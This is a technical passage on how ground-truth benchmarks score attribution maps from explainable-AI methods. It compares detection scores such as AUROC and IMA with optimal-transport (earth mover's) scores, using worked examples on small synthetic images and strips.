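The table gives the scores for the RIGID figure, for maps whose values are all different.

| Score | Random map, on average | Figure ranked first | 200 background pixels ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average precision | 0.02 | 1 | 0.13 |
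| Top-64 precision | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| PREC90, as worded | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| IMA | 0.02 | 0.02 to 1 | 0 to 0.24 |

The ranges for IMA show that the pixel ranking only loosely constrains it. When the figure's pixels rank first, IMA can be anywhere from just above chance to almost perfect. When 200 background pixels rank above the figure, IMA can't exceed 64/264. It approaches that limit if those pixels and the figure have nearly equal values and the rest of the image has values near zero.

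### Finding half the figure, or all of it and more

Two maps of the small T show how each score trades misses against false positives. The half-T map assigns importance 1 to two of the T's four pixels and 0 to everything else. The oversized map assigns 1 to all four T pixels and four background pixels, and 0 to the rest.

| Score | Half-T map | Oversized map |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.97 |
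| Average precision | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Top-4 precision, averaged over ties | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| PREC90 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IMA | 1 | 0.50 |

AUROC is much higher for the oversized map than for the half-T map. In the half-T map, the two missing T pixels have the value 0 and tie with the entire background, so they get only half credit for every pair. In the oversized map, each T pixel ties with only four of the 60 background pixels. AUROC therefore drops sharply with misses but barely changes with a few false positives, which is the reverse of what Wilming and colleagues wanted.

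If the classifier used only two pixels of the T, the half-T map is correct, and it gets a perfect score on both PREC90 and IMA. The oversized map scores only half as high on each, because half of its highlighted pixels are background. The two maps score about the same on average precision and top-k precision.

PREC90 gives a good result here because of the zeros in the maps. If we add tiny, varying amounts of noise to both backgrounds, and the two missing T pixels end up low in the order, the allowance of six background pixels applies. The half-T map's score then drops to 2/8 (0.25) and the oversized map's only to 4/10 (0.40), which reverses their ranking. IMA barely changes if the noise is small enough. IMA is therefore more dependable than PREC90, as worded, for scoring maps leniently on misses and strictly on false positives, although a method can score well on IMA by highlighting very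 little.

Wilming and colleagues noticed the effect of sparse maps in their results. Three of their methods highlighted only a few pixels. One of these was Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep a prediction unchanged. The three methods scored badly on both measures but were further behind the other methods on AUROC. Sparsity therefore explained part of their low AUROC, and the rest came from highlighting the wrong pixels. The methods ranked similarly on both measures.

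### The same scores in CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues introduced two scores with CLEVR-XAI, their benchmark of questions about rendered scenes. Relevance mass accuracy has the same formula as IMA, and relevance rank accuracy is top-k precision. Arras and colleagues wanted these scores to replace two measures borrowed from object detection, intersection over union and the pointing game. Intersection over union divides the overlap between the highlighted area and the object by the total area they cover together, so it is high only if the map fills the whole object. The pointing game checks whether the single most important pixel lies on the object, and a map that always marks the centre of the photograph does well at it.

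They say that their scores require only most of the relevance to lie on the object, and that the map need not match its outline. This is true of relevance mass accuracy but only partly true of relevance rank accuracy, as the half-T map shows. Rank accuracy is computed on the highest-ranked pixels, taking as many as the mask contains. If a map finds only half of the object, the score stays close to 0.5 unless the rest of the object still ranks above the background.

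A related problem arises when those remaining places go to pixels with equal values. Arras's *Code to evaluate XAI explanation methods* flattens the image into a list, sorts it by importance and takes the top entries. If hundreds of pixels have the value zero, their order after sorting depends on the sorting routine and on where they lie in the image. The score can then change when the object moves, even though the map is no better or worse. Averaging over all possible orders of the tied pixels, as in the table above, would avoid this.

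These scores also depend on the choice of mask. For the benchmark question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", one mask contains only that sphere and a broader one contains every object in the scene. Relevance mass accuracy is at least as high with the broader mask, because adding pixels can never lower the score. If a map scored 0.6 on the sphere and 0.9 on all objects, 30% of its importance would lie on the other objects and 10% on the background. This subtraction doesn't work for relevance rank accuracy, because a larger mask also increases the number of pixels that count as highlighted.

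### From raw attributions to one positive number per pixel

All these scores need a single non-negative value for each pixel, but for a colour image attribution methods usually return three, one each for red, green and blue, and some may be negative. If a pixel has the values 0.5, −0.5 and 0, adding them gives an importance of zero, while adding their absolute values gives 1. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to combine the values. They tried ten ways, and for each attribution method and score they reported the one that gave the best result.

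Some of these choices affect only IMA. Ranking pixels by the length of their three-value vectors gives the same order as ranking them by the squared length, so AUROC and top-k precision don't change. But squaring gives large values more weight, which raises IMA if those values lie inside the mask.

The treatment of negative values affects every score. If a map has +3 on one mask pixel, −3 on one background pixel and zero elsewhere, taking absolute values gives an IMA of 0.5, while setting negative values to zero gives 1. Absolute values are the stricter choice, and they suit a mask that marks informative features but not which class each one favours. IMAs computed in these two ways are not comparable.

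### Detection scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these scores, often under new names and with hand-drawn masks on real images. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a method that draws one smooth outline around the part of an image that a classifier needs. It reported both CLEVR-XAI scores on 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO, another large image collection. On ImageNet, with a standard classifier, Integrated Gradients had a slightly higher rank accuracy than the new method (0.61 against 0.60) but a much lower mass accuracy (0.63 against 0.78). The new method's maps are nearly zero outside the outline, which raises their mass accuracy. Both mass accuracies are hard to interpret without the chance level, because the object often fills a large part of an ImageNet photograph.

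In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested different starting images for Integrated Gradients in medical imaging. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, and a "false positive attribution rate" equal to one minus relevance mass accuracy. This rate is the share of importance that lies outside the mask, whereas the false-positive rate of an ROC curve is the share of the background that the map marks. They also capped each map at its 99.9th percentile before scoring, so that a few extreme pixels (about 262 in an image of 512 by 512) could not dominate. On recordings of pressure in the gullet, two kinds of map had almost the same precision-recall area, 0.33 and 0.32, but different shares of importance inside the diseased region. The share was 13% for the difference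 between the recording and a generated healthy version of it, and 28% for Integrated Gradients with the healthy version as the starting image.

A share of 28% can also be worse than chance. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) studied networks that predict a direction, such as where a person is looking. They built images in which one half determines the direction and the other affects only the output vector's length, which a later step discards. Their "attribution mass ratio" is IMA with the informative half as the mask, so a map with no information scores about 0.5. Standard attribution put up to 72% of its importance on the irrelevant half, giving a ratio as low as 0.28. For the RIGID figure, with 64 of 4,096 pixels, 0.28 would be 18 times the chance level.

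## Scoring a map by transport cost: the earth mover's distance

Detection scores do not depend on how far an error lies from the mask. Transport cost weights each error by its distance, so it penalizes a near miss much less than a distant one.

### Piles, holes and the cheapest plan

Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) introduces it with a worker who has to shovel a heap of sand into a new shape with the least effort. To score an attribution map, we treat each pixel's importance as a pile of sand of that size, and each pixel of the mask as a hole. The holes are all the same size and together hold exactly as much sand as the piles contain. A plan specifies how much sand moves from each pile to each hole. Its total is the sum, over all moves, of the amount of sand times the distance, and the transport cost is the smallest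 total of any plan that fills every hole.

In Monge's version, all the sand from one place had to go to the same destination. Leonid Kantorovich dropped this rule in 1942 and let a pile be split among several holes. Scoring attribution maps requires such splitting, because one very bright pixel may hold enough importance to fill a dozen target pixels.

Kantorovich's version is a linear programme, which means that both the cost and the constraints are simple weighted sums. Let a_i be the share of the map's importance on pixel i, and b_j the share of the mask on pixel j, which is 1/k for each of the k mask pixels and 0 elsewhere. D_ij is the distance between the two pixels, and P_ij is the amount that moves from i to j. The programme is

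minimise Σ P_ij × D_ij over all pairs i, j
subject to
Σ_j P_ij = a_i for every pixel i
Σ_i P_ij = b_j for every pixel j
P_ij ≥ 0

The two equations are called marginal constraints because they fix the row and column totals of the table P. The first counts all of the map's importance, wherever it lies. The second requires the sand to fill the whole mask evenly, including any pixels to which the map assigns no importance.

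When D is an ordinary distance, the transport cost is a distance too, as Peyré and Cuturi show. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so the cost between the map and one mask is at most the cost between the map and another mask plus the cost between the two masks. If someone draws a mask two pixels too far to the left, the cost changes by at most two pixels. The same mistake could make a small figure lose all its true positives. Bylinskii and colleagues give this tolerance of position errors as one reason to measure distance.

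### From a map to a transport score

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues turn the cost into a score in six steps.

1. Take the absolute value of each pixel's importance.
2. Divide the map by its total and the mask by its number of pixels, so that each sums to 1.
3. Calculate the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between every pair of pixels.
4. Solve the linear programme with the Python Optimal Transport library.
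5. Divide the cost by the largest distance between any two pixels.
6. Subtract the result from 1.

As a formula,

transport score = 1 − (transport cost) / (largest distance)

The largest distance is between opposite corners of the image, which is 63 × √2, or 89.1 pixels, in a 64-by-64 image. A map that matches the mask exactly scores 1. A map scores 0 only if all its importance is in one corner and the whole mask is in the opposite corner, so in practice scores near 0 don't occur. A map of zeros can't be normalized because its total is zero, so a benchmark needs a separate rule for it.

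The two misplaced T shapes from the beginning both had a precision and a recall of zero, but their transport costs differ. In an 8-by-8 image the largest distance is 9.9 pixels. The T that sits two rows too low has a cost of 2 and a score of 0.80, while the T in the opposite corner has a cost of about 7.8 and a score of 0.21.

The correct map can assign different amounts of importance to different features. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) presents images of circles, squares and crosses whose labels depend on the number of each shape, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The correct map therefore places more importance on circles than on crosses. Transport cost can use these graded values directly, whereas a detection score would have to reduce them to yes or no.

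### A strip of ten pixels

In two dimensions, finding the optimal transport plan requires a computer, except in special cases. Peyré and Cuturi derive a simpler method for distributions on a line. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two running totals, one for the map and one for the mask, each taken from left to right.

For example, a strip has 10 pixels, of which pixels 3 and 4 are the true ones, and a uniform map gives every pixel an importance of 0.1.

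| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, running total | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Mask, running total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The differences sum to 2.6. The shortcut works because each difference is the amount of sand that has to cross the border between that pixel and the next. For instance, the holes up to and including pixel 4 have room for all the sand, but the piles there hold only 0.4 of it, so 0.6 has to cross from the right. Each crossing moves sand by one pixel, so adding up the amounts that cross gives the total of mass times distance.

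The largest distance on the strip is 9, so the uniform map's transport score is 1 − 2.6/9 = 0.71.

### A high chance level that moves with the mask

A uniform map contains no information about the classifier or the image, and 0.71 looks like a respectable result. The reason is that the score divides by the longest possible journey, while most sand on the strip has only a short way to go. Moving the mask also changes the result:

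| True pixels | Cost of the uniform map | Its transport score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| 3 and 4 | 2.6 | 0.71 |
| 5 and 6 | 2.0 | 0.78 |

In images, too, the uniform map's score depends on where the feature is. If we treat a small figure in a 64-by-64 image as a single point, the uniform map scores about 0.73 when the figure is in the centre and falls towards 0.45 as it approaches a corner. A map of random numbers scores about the same, because its bright and dark pixels even out over short distances. The chance level therefore varies between images in the RIGID task, where the figure's position changes. A score of 0.70 could be below chance on one image and well above it on another.

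AUROC doesn't have this problem, since its chance level is 0.5 for every mask. One way to give transport cost a similar fixed point is to divide by the cost of the uniform map instead of the largest distance:

rescaled score = 1 − (transport cost) / (cost of the uniform map)

A perfect map still gets 1, the uniform map gets 0, and a map worse than uniform gets a negative number. Suppose the true pixels are 3 and 4 and a map puts half its importance on pixel 5 and half on pixel 6. The cost is 2, so the transport score is 0.78 and the rescaled score is 0.23. The rescaled score shows more clearly how little the map improves on the uniform map.

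Rescaling sets a common zero point but doesn't make scores comparable across all masks. The same two-pixel shift gets a rescaled score of 0.5 if the true pixels are 1 and 2, but 0 if they are 5 and 6, because the uniform map's transport cost is then also 2. Clark and colleagues don't rescale, but they score random maps alongside the attribution methods, so readers can compare them by eye.

### Is the score lenient to missed features?

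Clark and colleagues meant the transport score to penalise misses lightly, because a classifier may use only part of the mask. They concede that it does not ignore misses completely. As evidence, they compare four example maps on an 8-by-8 image. The map that highlights part of the true figure scores better than the one that traces its outline, which scores worst of the four.

They are right for a compact figure. With true pixels 3 and 4, a map entirely on pixel 3 has to move half its importance by one pixel, so it scores 1 − 0.5/9 = 0.94. The figures in RIGID fit into a box of 12 by 8 pixels before blurring, so importance that starts on the figure never has to move more than about 13 pixels. A map that stays on the figure therefore scores at least 0.85, however little of the figure it covers.

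The penalty for missing a true pixel depends on how far it is from the pixels the map found. Suppose the true pixels are 2 and 9. If a map puts all its importance on pixel 2, half the importance must move seven pixels to reach pixel 9, so the transport cost is 3.5 and the score is 0.61. A uniform map has a transport cost of only 1.4 and a score of 0.84, because each true pixel can receive its share of the importance from the five pixels nearest to it.

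So the map with no false positives scores worse than the map with no information. If the classifier used only pixel 2, the map with the worse score is also the correct one. On this strip, a map with all its importance on any single pixel from 2 to 9 has a transport cost of 3.5, so the score can't distinguish either true pixel from the background between them. Dividing the importance between pixels 5 and 6, neither of which is in the mask, gives a cost of 3, which is also better than the correct map's. After rescaling, the correct map looks even worse, with a score of 1 − 3.5/1.4 = −1.5.

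Bylinskii and colleagues observe that maps which spread their density over a larger area generally have a higher transport cost. This is true when people look at one spot in a picture, but not when the target has two distant parts, as in three of the four *XAI-TRIS* tasks.

The mask for LIN and MULT contains both shapes, although a classifier can solve LIN by checking for the T alone. Suppose the T is centred 16 pixels from the top and left edges and the L is centred 16 pixels from the bottom and right edges, so their centres are about 45 pixels apart. If a map highlights only the T, half its importance has to move that far, which gives a transport cost of about 22.6 and a score of 0.75. If we again treat each shape as a point, a uniform map has a cost of about 20.2 and a score of 0.77.

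XOR has the same two-part mask, but there the charge is fair, because a classifier needs both shapes.

In *EXACT*, Clark and colleagues explain that a score of 1 means the map covers the mask perfectly and evenly. In their 2026 study of whitening, they count a map as correct if it highlights any subset of the figure, but use transport cost to measure correctness. These two descriptions can't both hold, because the second marginal constraint requires even coverage.

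In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) add a second measure, the share of importance outside the mask, because they argue that a score should largely ignore misses. But they still tune each attribution method's settings to minimise transport cost. If the classifier uses only part of the mask, this tuning favours settings that spread importance over the rest of the mask.

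### Suppressors are cheap near misses

Weighting errors by distance also has an effect that works against the purpose of these benchmarks. Clark and colleagues create suppressor variables by smoothing the noise over a width (standard deviation) of 10 pixels, so noise pixels 8 pixels apart have a correlation of about 0.85. The most useful suppressors are therefore right beside the figure.

Suppose half of a map's importance lies on such pixels and has to move 8 pixels on average. The transport cost is then 4 and the score is 0.96, although half of what the map highlights has no link to the label. The share of importance inside the mask (IMA) would be 0.5. This may help explain why Clark and colleagues see the harm from correlated backgrounds most clearly in IMA when they compare the RIGID results.

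Whether the low penalty is a fault depends on how the map is used. A radiologist using the map to find a lesion will still find it if the bright area extends past the lesion's edge. But a scientist who wants to know which genes or brain regions are linked to a disease will be misled if the map highlights a neighbour that isn't linked to it.

### Letting a map skip part of the mask

Since the second marginal constraint causes the trouble with missed features, the simplest remedy is to drop it. The sand must still end up in the mask, but the holes no longer have a size. Each pile then goes to the nearest hole, and the cost becomes

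one-sided cost = Σ a_i × (distance from pixel i to the nearest mask pixel)

This cost is the mean distance from the map's pixels to the mask, weighted by importance, and computing it doesn't require a linear programme. It equals the share of importance outside the mask times the mean distance of that share from the mask, so it reflects both the amount of false-positive attribution and how far away it is. The table compares both costs on the strip with true pixels 2 and 9, with each cost divided by 9 to give a score.

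| Map | Transport cost | Score | One-sided cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on pixel 2, half on pixel 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All on pixel 2 | 3.5 | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on pixel 5, half on pixel 6 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| Uniform | 1.4 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 0.84 |

The map on pixel 2 now scores highest, as it should if the classifier used only that pixel. The uniform map still scores 0.84, so the one-sided cost needs rescaling as much as the ordinary one does. The one-sided cost also gives a perfect score to any map with a single bright pixel inside the mask, even if the classifier used the whole figure.

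A compromise is to give each hole a limit larger than its fair share. If every mask pixel can take up to twice its share, a map has to cover at least half of the mask to score 1. In LIN, a map of the T alone would score 1 and a single bright pixel would not. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) lists a one-sided problem among the variants of partial transport, in which some mass may stay where it is. For attribution maps, the holes must have more total room than there is sand, because if the totals are equal, moving all the sand fills every hole and the relaxation changes nothing.

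Ordinary partial transport is less suitable. It fixes the amount of mass to move, say half, and the solver picks the half with the lowest transport cost. A map entirely on pixel 2 would then have zero cost, which is what we want. But on the strip with true pixels 3 and 4, a map with half its importance on pixel 3 and half on pixel 10 would also have zero cost, because the solver ignores the importance on pixel 10. A benchmark should leave only misses unpenalized, but partial transport treats false positives the same way.

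Another version lets the solver leave mass unmatched for a penalty. On the strip with true pixels 2 and 9, suppose that the penalty for leaving one unit of importance and one unit of mask unmatched is 2 in total. The solver then moves no mass more than two pixels, so the map on pixel 2 costs 1.0 and the uniform map 1.2. If the penalty is 3, they cost 1.5 and 1.4, so the uniform map now has the lower cost. *Take It or Leave It* (2026) describes the same sensitivity to the penalty in a test on simulated data from two radar instruments. With a low penalty, the solver left energy unmatched that both instruments had recorded in slightly different places. With a high penalty, it also moved noise. The paper proposes setting separate penalties for the two sides and for each location. For an attribution map, that would allow a high penalty for unmatched importance and a low one for unfilled mask.

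Unbalanced transport doesn't require the two totals to be equal. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2015) treats equal totals as a major restriction of the classical theory and develops a framework that also allows mass to appear and disappear. Many versions replace the marginal constraints with penalties for violating them, so the result depends on the weight of the penalty in ways that are hard to predict. *Extremal Domain Translation with Neural Optimal Transport* (2023) makes this objection, arguing that it is difficult to control how the mass spreads without hard constraints. That work ran both partial and unbalanced transport with ready-made functions from the Python library that Clark and colleagues use, so a benchmark could adopt either without a new solver.

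Even so, no published benchmark of attribution maps appears to use one-sided or unbalanced transport to excuse missed features. The nearest thing is a formula that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used in the work on circles and crosses and again in a comparison of 13 methods, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*. It moves as much mass as the smaller of the two totals allows, and then adds a penalty for the rest:

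cost = (cheapest partial move) + |total of map − total of mask| × (largest distance)

If the map and the mask both sum to 1, the penalty is zero and the formula gives the ordinary transport cost. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe both as probability distributions, which would make the totals equal, but one of their results suggests that the totals differed. On one dataset, RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records the change in output, has an average cost of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. If the shapes are equally likely to be anywhere in the image, even a map with all its importance in the corner farthest from them would average no more than about 0.76 without the penalty. The penalty was therefore probably above zero, which would make the result depend on how much importance RISE assigned in total as well as on where it put it.

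### Exact and approximate solutions

Transport cost takes far longer to compute than a detection score. *Parallel Unbalanced Optimal Transport Regularization for Large Scale Imaging Problems* (2019) points to the size of the linear programme, which has about N² unknowns for N pixels. A full plan for a 64-by-64 image has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. A full plan for the 128-by-128 brain scans that Gjølbye and colleagues also used to test their method has 268 million. The solver can leave out pixels with no hole, so a 64-by-64 image with an unblurred figure of 64 pixels needs only 64 × 4,096 entries, or 262,144.

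The Python library solves the programme with a version of the network simplex method. It starts from a valid plan and reroutes mass to lower the transport cost until no change lowers it further. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) gives a general running time of order n³ for exact methods on the simplest version of the problem, which pairs n points with n others. At that rate, doubling an image's width and height would multiply the time by 64.

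Clark and colleagues report that scoring each combination of task and background took about 24 hours on six processor threads. They don't say how much of that time was spent calculating transport, but their other measures need little more than sorting and adding. For researchers with less computing power, they recommend the 8-by-8 version of the data, where a full transport plan has only 4,096 entries.

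The usual way to save time is entropic regularisation, which adds a term that rewards spread-out plans:

minimise Σ P_ij × D_ij + ε × Σ P_ij × log P_ij

Here ε is a small positive number. The best plan now has the form

P_ij = u_i × exp(−D_ij / ε) × v_j

and the only unknowns are one multiplier u_i for each pile and one multiplier v_j for each hole. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by turns. It sets the u values so that the row totals are right, then the v values so that the column totals are right, which disturbs the rows a little, and repeats until both fit. According to *Optimal Transport Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the time grows with n² instead of n³, but it also rises steeply as the required accuracy increases. For groups of fewer than 30 points, the exact solver in the Python library proved both faster and more accurate.

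The approximation is biased, as an example on the strip shows. If the true pixels are 3 and 4 and the map is perfect, the exact plan moves nothing. With ε = 1, the entropic plan swaps about 27% of the mass between the two pixels, because the entropy term favors spread-out plans. The distance part of the cost is then 0.27, and the perfect map scores 0.97. With ε = 0.1, the error nearly disappears. In a 64-by-64 image, a bias of one or two pixels would change the score by about 0.02 at most, which is small but could change a close ranking. Researchers who use Sinkhorn's algorithm should therefore report ε and use the same value for all methods.

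This shortcut needs more care with partial transport. *On Partial Optimal Transport* (2023) found that an existing version of Sinkhorn's algorithm for partial problems can return plans that break the constraints, in which case the reported cost is not the cost of a valid plan. A benchmark that uses such a solver should check the plan's row and column totals. The one-sided cost avoids this problem because it needs only the distance from each pixel to the mask.

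### Text and tables have no obvious distance

Pixels and points in a time series have positions, so there is a natural distance between any two of them. Because time runs along a line, the method of running totals gives the exact earth mover's distance for a time series in a single pass. Most other data have no natural distance between features. In a table with columns for age, salary and blood pressure, nothing determines whether age is closer to salary or to blood pressure. A researcher could measure distance by counting columns, but the score would then change if someone reordered the table.

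In text, distance could be measured by counting words. If the key word in a film review is "good" and a map highlights the word before it, the transport cost is small, and it is the same whether that word is "not", which reverses the meaning, or "a", which is of no interest. Distances based on grammar or similarity of meaning would give different scores, and each choice would need to be justified. In *EXACT*, Clark and colleagues plan benchmarks for text and tables but define the transport score only with distances between pixels.

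In a table, correlation between columns would be a poor substitute for distance if the benchmark includes suppressors. A suppressor is useful because it is correlated with a true feature, so counting strongly correlated columns as close would give the most misleading errors the smallest penalties.

The neutral option is to set the distance between any two different features to 1. The transport cost is then the share of importance that has to move at all:

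cost = ½ × Σ |a_i − b_i| = 1 − Σ min(a_i, b_i)

(Peyré and Cuturi state this result without the factor of one half.) The last sum is the overlap between the map and the mask, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reported as a separate measure alongside transport cost. On the dataset where RISE had an average cost of 0.91, Guided Backpropagation ranked first of the 13 methods by transport cost but seventh by overlap. They attribute such disagreements to faint noise in empty parts of the image, which lowers the overlap much more than it raises the transport cost. If all distances were equal, the two measures would agree by definition, and there would be no reason to use transport, because the score would no longer depend on where the errors are.

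## Reading the scores together on one worked example

The strip of ten pixels, with pixels 3 and 4 again the true ones, makes it easy to work out every score by hand and see where the scores disagree. Each of the five maps below has a total importance of 1. The precision column gives the average over all orderings of tied pixels.

| Map | AUROC | Top-2 precision | IMA | Transport score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
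| Single pixel: all importance on pixel 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Faint background: 0.3 on each true pixel, 0.05 on each other pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Uniform: 0.1 on every pixel | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Near miss: half each on pixels 5 and 6 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Far miss: half each on pixels 9 and 10 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The uniform map gives the chance level for each column. An AUROC of 0.75 is halfway between chance and perfect, while a transport score of 0.75 is barely better than chance. No map comes first in every column. The faint-background map has the best AUROC and precision, and the single-pixel map has the best IMA and transport score.

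### Near and far misses

The near miss and the far miss have the same three detection scores because neither map puts any importance on a true pixel. Their AUROC is 0.375 rather than 0 because each true pixel ranks below the two highlighted pixels but ties with the other six false pixels. Their transport scores are far apart because the transport cost is 2 for the near miss and 6 for the far miss. The uniform map's transport score falls between them.

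The near miss should score higher than the uniform map if readers only want to locate the figure. If they want to know which pixels carry information about the label, the uniform map is better because a fifth of its importance falls on those pixels.

The near miss could also come from a method that ignores the image. Pixels 5 and 6 are the middle of the strip, so a method that always highlighted the centre would return exactly this map. Over all nine possible positions of the two-pixel figure, this centre map has an average transport score of 0.75, against 0.68 for the uniform map, although its average AUROC is only 0.51. A method that landed two pixels from the figure every time would have an average transport score of 0.78, only 0.03 more than the centre map. A benchmark that reports transport scores should therefore include a centre map among its baselines.

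### Part of the figure, or all of it with a faint background

The single-pixel map ranks above the faint-background map on some scores and below it on others. If the classifier used only pixel 3, the single-pixel map is correct, and the faint-background map has 70% of its importance on pixels the classifier ignored. If the classifier used both pixels, the single-pixel map misses one of them.

In their work on whitening, Clark and colleagues adopt a rule that accepts any subset of the figure as correct. The single-pixel map is perfect under this rule, but its precision is 0.56 and its transport score is 0.94. It gets a perfect score only on IMA. Its precision is also far below that of the faint-background map, even though that map has 40% of its importance outside the mask. A benchmark that accepts subsets as correct should therefore also report IMA.

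The AUROC of the single-pixel map can also depend on the software. Bylinskii and colleagues describe a version, common in eye-movement research, that adds a tiny random number to every pixel to break ties. Pixel 4 then takes a random place among the nine pixels that were tied at zero. The AUROC is still 0.75 on average, but it can range from 0.5 to 1 in a single run.

### Squaring the map

If we square the faint-background map, each true pixel becomes 0.09 and each of the others becomes 0.0025. Dividing by the new total of 0.2 gives 0.45 and 0.0125. Squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels, so AUROC and precision stay at 1. But IMA rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and the transport score rises from 0.86 to 0.96, which is now better than the single-pixel map's.

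Taking square roots instead lowers IMA to 0.38 and the transport score to 0.776, just below the near miss's 0.778. So a map that ranks both true pixels first can have a lower transport score than a map that assigns no attribution to either.

Researchers can make this choice without noticing, for example when they combine the three values of a colour pixel. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, build the choice into a score, a "soft" version of the pointing game:

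soft pointing game = (sum of importance^α inside the mask) / (sum of importance^α over the whole image)

With α = 1, this score is IMA. As α grows, the highest values dominate and the score approaches the ordinary pointing game, which checks only whether the top pixel lies in the mask. The faint-background map scores 0.60 at α = 1, 0.90 at α = 2 and 0.997 at α = 4, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports α.

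The MIT Saliency Benchmark, which ranks models that predict where people look, faced the same problem. Until September 2014, its organisers changed the values in every submitted map to fit one common distribution, keeping the pixels in the same rank order, to try to remove arbitrary differences in scale. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, this inflated some models' scores and deflated others', and the organisers now score maps as submitted.

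Thresholding is a more drastic transformation, since it reduces each value to yes or no. Karagoz and colleagues tested four attribution methods to see which form of the same answer each matched best: the filled region, its boundary, a box around it or a point inside it. When they switched from graded maps to thresholded ones, the best match changed for three of the four methods on a set of chest scans and for one on simple drawn shapes.

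### A real case of right order and wrong amounts

LIME's scores disagreed in a similar way in the experiments on bird silhouettes in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. LIME had the best AUROC of six methods (0.93) but the worst overlap with the correct map (0.29). Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti explain that LIME first divides the image into segments, which separate the bird from the background quite well. LIME therefore gives the background little importance, but it divides the remaining importance wrongly among the wings, beak and other parts.

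Their explanation for the methods with low AUROCs is less convincing. The plain gradient had an AUROC of 0.50 and Integrated Gradients 0.51, both with overlaps of 0.38. The paper attributes these low AUROCs to a penalty for maps that concentrate on the centre. But Bylinskii and colleagues ascribe that penalty to a variant of AUROC that compares true pixels with pixels from places where people looked in other images. The paper used a different variant, which draws the comparison pixels evenly from the whole image.

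The real cause could be the thresholds, which the standard code for this variant moves in steps of 0.1. Suppose a map of the strip has the value 1 on pixel 3, 0.05 on pixel 4 and 0.01 everywhere else. Both true pixels rank above the background, so the exact AUROC is 1. With steps of 0.1, every threshold above zero marks only pixel 3, and the area is 0.75, as if pixel 4 had no importance. Gradient maps often have a few very high values and many low ones, so coarse steps could push their AUROC towards 0.5 even if the ranking is good.

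The gradient's overlap scores have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean is 0.48, which occurs only if every score is 0 or 1. Most of the images must therefore have scored close to 0 or 1, and few can have scored near the mean.

### The outline of a shape and a part of it

An attribution map can also trace the edge of a figure instead of filling it. This is plausible for a convolutional network, whose filters often respond to changes in brightness. Clark and colleagues compare "explanation strategies" in an appendix to *XAI-TRIS*, and an outline scored below a map of part of the figure.

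To see how far this holds, suppose a four-pixel T lies away from the edges of an 8-by-8 image and its outline is the eight pixels that share a side with it.

| Map | IMA | Transport score |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring pixels of the T's bar | 1 | 0.939 |
| Outline | 0 | 0.894 |
| One end of the T's bar | 1 | 0.889 |

Half of the T scores better than the outline, as in Clark and colleagues' example. But a single pixel at the end of the bar scores slightly worse than the outline, because three quarters of its importance has to move, some of it by two pixels. All of the outline's importance has to move, but nearly all of it by only one pixel.

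With larger figures, a map entirely outside the figure can score higher than one that fills half of it. For example, the figure could be a filled circle with a radius of 10 pixels in a 64-by-64 image, and the first map a thin ring half a pixel outside its edge. Points in a filled circle lie on average two thirds of the radius from the centre, or 6.7 pixels. The ring's importance therefore moves inwards by 10.5 − 6.7 = 3.8 pixels on average, which gives a score of 0.957. A map that evenly fills only the left half of the circle has a centre of mass 4.2 pixels from the circle's centre. Its importance must move at least that far on average, so its score is at most 0.952.

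The difference is tiny, but it is in the wrong direction if the aim is to penalise false positives more than misses. The ring lies entirely outside the mask and the half-circle entirely inside it, so IMA is 0 for the ring and 1 for the half-circle. The ranking in the appendix therefore depends on the size and shape of the figure.

Karagoz and colleagues use another score based on distance, the average distance between a true pixel and a unit of importance over all possible pairs. Transport cost uses only the pairing with the least total distance, so it is zero for a perfect map, but this average is not. If the true pixels on the strip are 3, 4 and 5, a map spread evenly over them has an average distance of 0.89 pixels, while a map with everything on the middle pixel has 0.67. Lower is better, so in this example the map that covers only a third of the figure gets the better score, even though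 Karagoz and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how well a map covers the true structure.

### What carries over from research on eye movements

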